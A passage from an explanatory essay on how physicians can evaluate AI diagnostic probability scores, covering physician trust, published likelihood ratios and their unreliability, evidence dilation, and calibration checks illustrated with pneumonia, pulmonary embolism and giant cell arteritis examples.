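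The reply is that doctors must be able to check a score before they can use it safely. In *Do I Trust the AI?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 37 physicians evaluate case analyses from models and from other doctors. The physicians' opinion of a model rose with its results on standard medical tests, but by less and less as those results improved. Xu and colleagues argue that even a strong model may fail in practice if doctors can't judge what it is good at. A doctor who sees a large weight on an unexpected finding can't tell whether it is an insight or an error without some explanation of where the weight came from.

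This is a good reason to show doctors the evidence behind a score, but a weak reason to treat their agreement as proof that the score is right. For example, the program by Beckwith and colleagues that ranks genetic diseases draws a green bar for each finding that supports a disease and a red bar for each finding that counts against it. The length of each bar shows the likelihood ratio. A doctor who disagrees with a bar can look up how often the finding occurs in the disease. The nearest equivalent for a removal score is to print the published likelihood ratio beside it.

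Published ratios are calculated from patient data, so doctors' tendency to overestimate doesn't affect them, but they can still be unreliable. The reference answers in the Istanbul survey imply that a positive chest X-ray multiplies the odds of pneumonia by about 1.3, half the American figure for the same test. The survey's reference answer of a 0.04% chance of infection after a negative COVID-19 test is even harder to accept, because it would require a test that misses fewer than one infection in a thousand.

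*The information mismatch, and how to fix it* (2025) describes another problem with how doctors use these figures. The starting probability usually reflects everything known about the patient, but the test's published accuracy is an average over many kinds of patients. The clicking-jaw example showed how wrong such an average can be for one patient. The reference answer for pneumonia probably has the same problem, with a starting probability that accounts for the woman's fever and breath sounds and a ratio of 2.6 that doesn't.

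Sometimes the published evidence is too uncertain to set a standard. *Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test* (2026) describes *dilation*, in which any result of a test leaves a doctor with a wider range of possible probabilities than before. Suppose the published studies of a symptom allow any likelihood ratio from 0.8 to 1.8. If a patient starts at exactly 30% and has the symptom, the new probability is somewhere between 26% and 44%. Nobody could tell from those studies whether a model should raise or lower its probability.

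Doctors' estimates can be checked against patient outcomes, which don't depend on anyone's opinion of a finding, and the estimates sometimes hold up well. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* includes a study of 2,477 emergency patients with suspected pulmonary embolism, of whom 6% had one. Counting a probability of at least 15% as positive, doctors identified 69% of the embolisms, compared with 62% for the Wells score, a scoring rule similar to the Geneva score. They correctly cleared 72% of the patients without an embolism, compared with 75% for the Wells score. Doctors who overestimate probabilities on paper can evidently still sort real patients about as well as a formal rule.

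This result concerns each judgement as a whole. Measuring the weight of one finding from outcomes takes many more patients, because it requires comparing patients whose records are otherwise alike. Suppose a researcher finds 100 such patients with suspected giant cell arteritis. Jaw pain occurs in 11 of the 30 who have the disease and 5 of the 70 who don't. The likelihood ratio is 5.1, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 14. That interval is too wide to distinguish a model with errors as large as GPT-4's from one with no error.

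A researcher can get some of the same information from a larger and more varied group by checking a model's calibration separately in patients with and without the finding. Among patients with jaw pain in the pooled studies, 68% had the disease. A model that started from the right probability but gave jaw pain a ratio of 10 would predict 81% for them, 13 points too high. The check can't prove that jaw pain caused the excess, since these patients may share other symptoms that the model weights too heavily. Removing jaw pain from their records would help to show whether it did. If the log-odds fell by about 2.3, the model's weight for jaw pain would account for the error. If they fell by about 1.6, the error would come from something else in the record.
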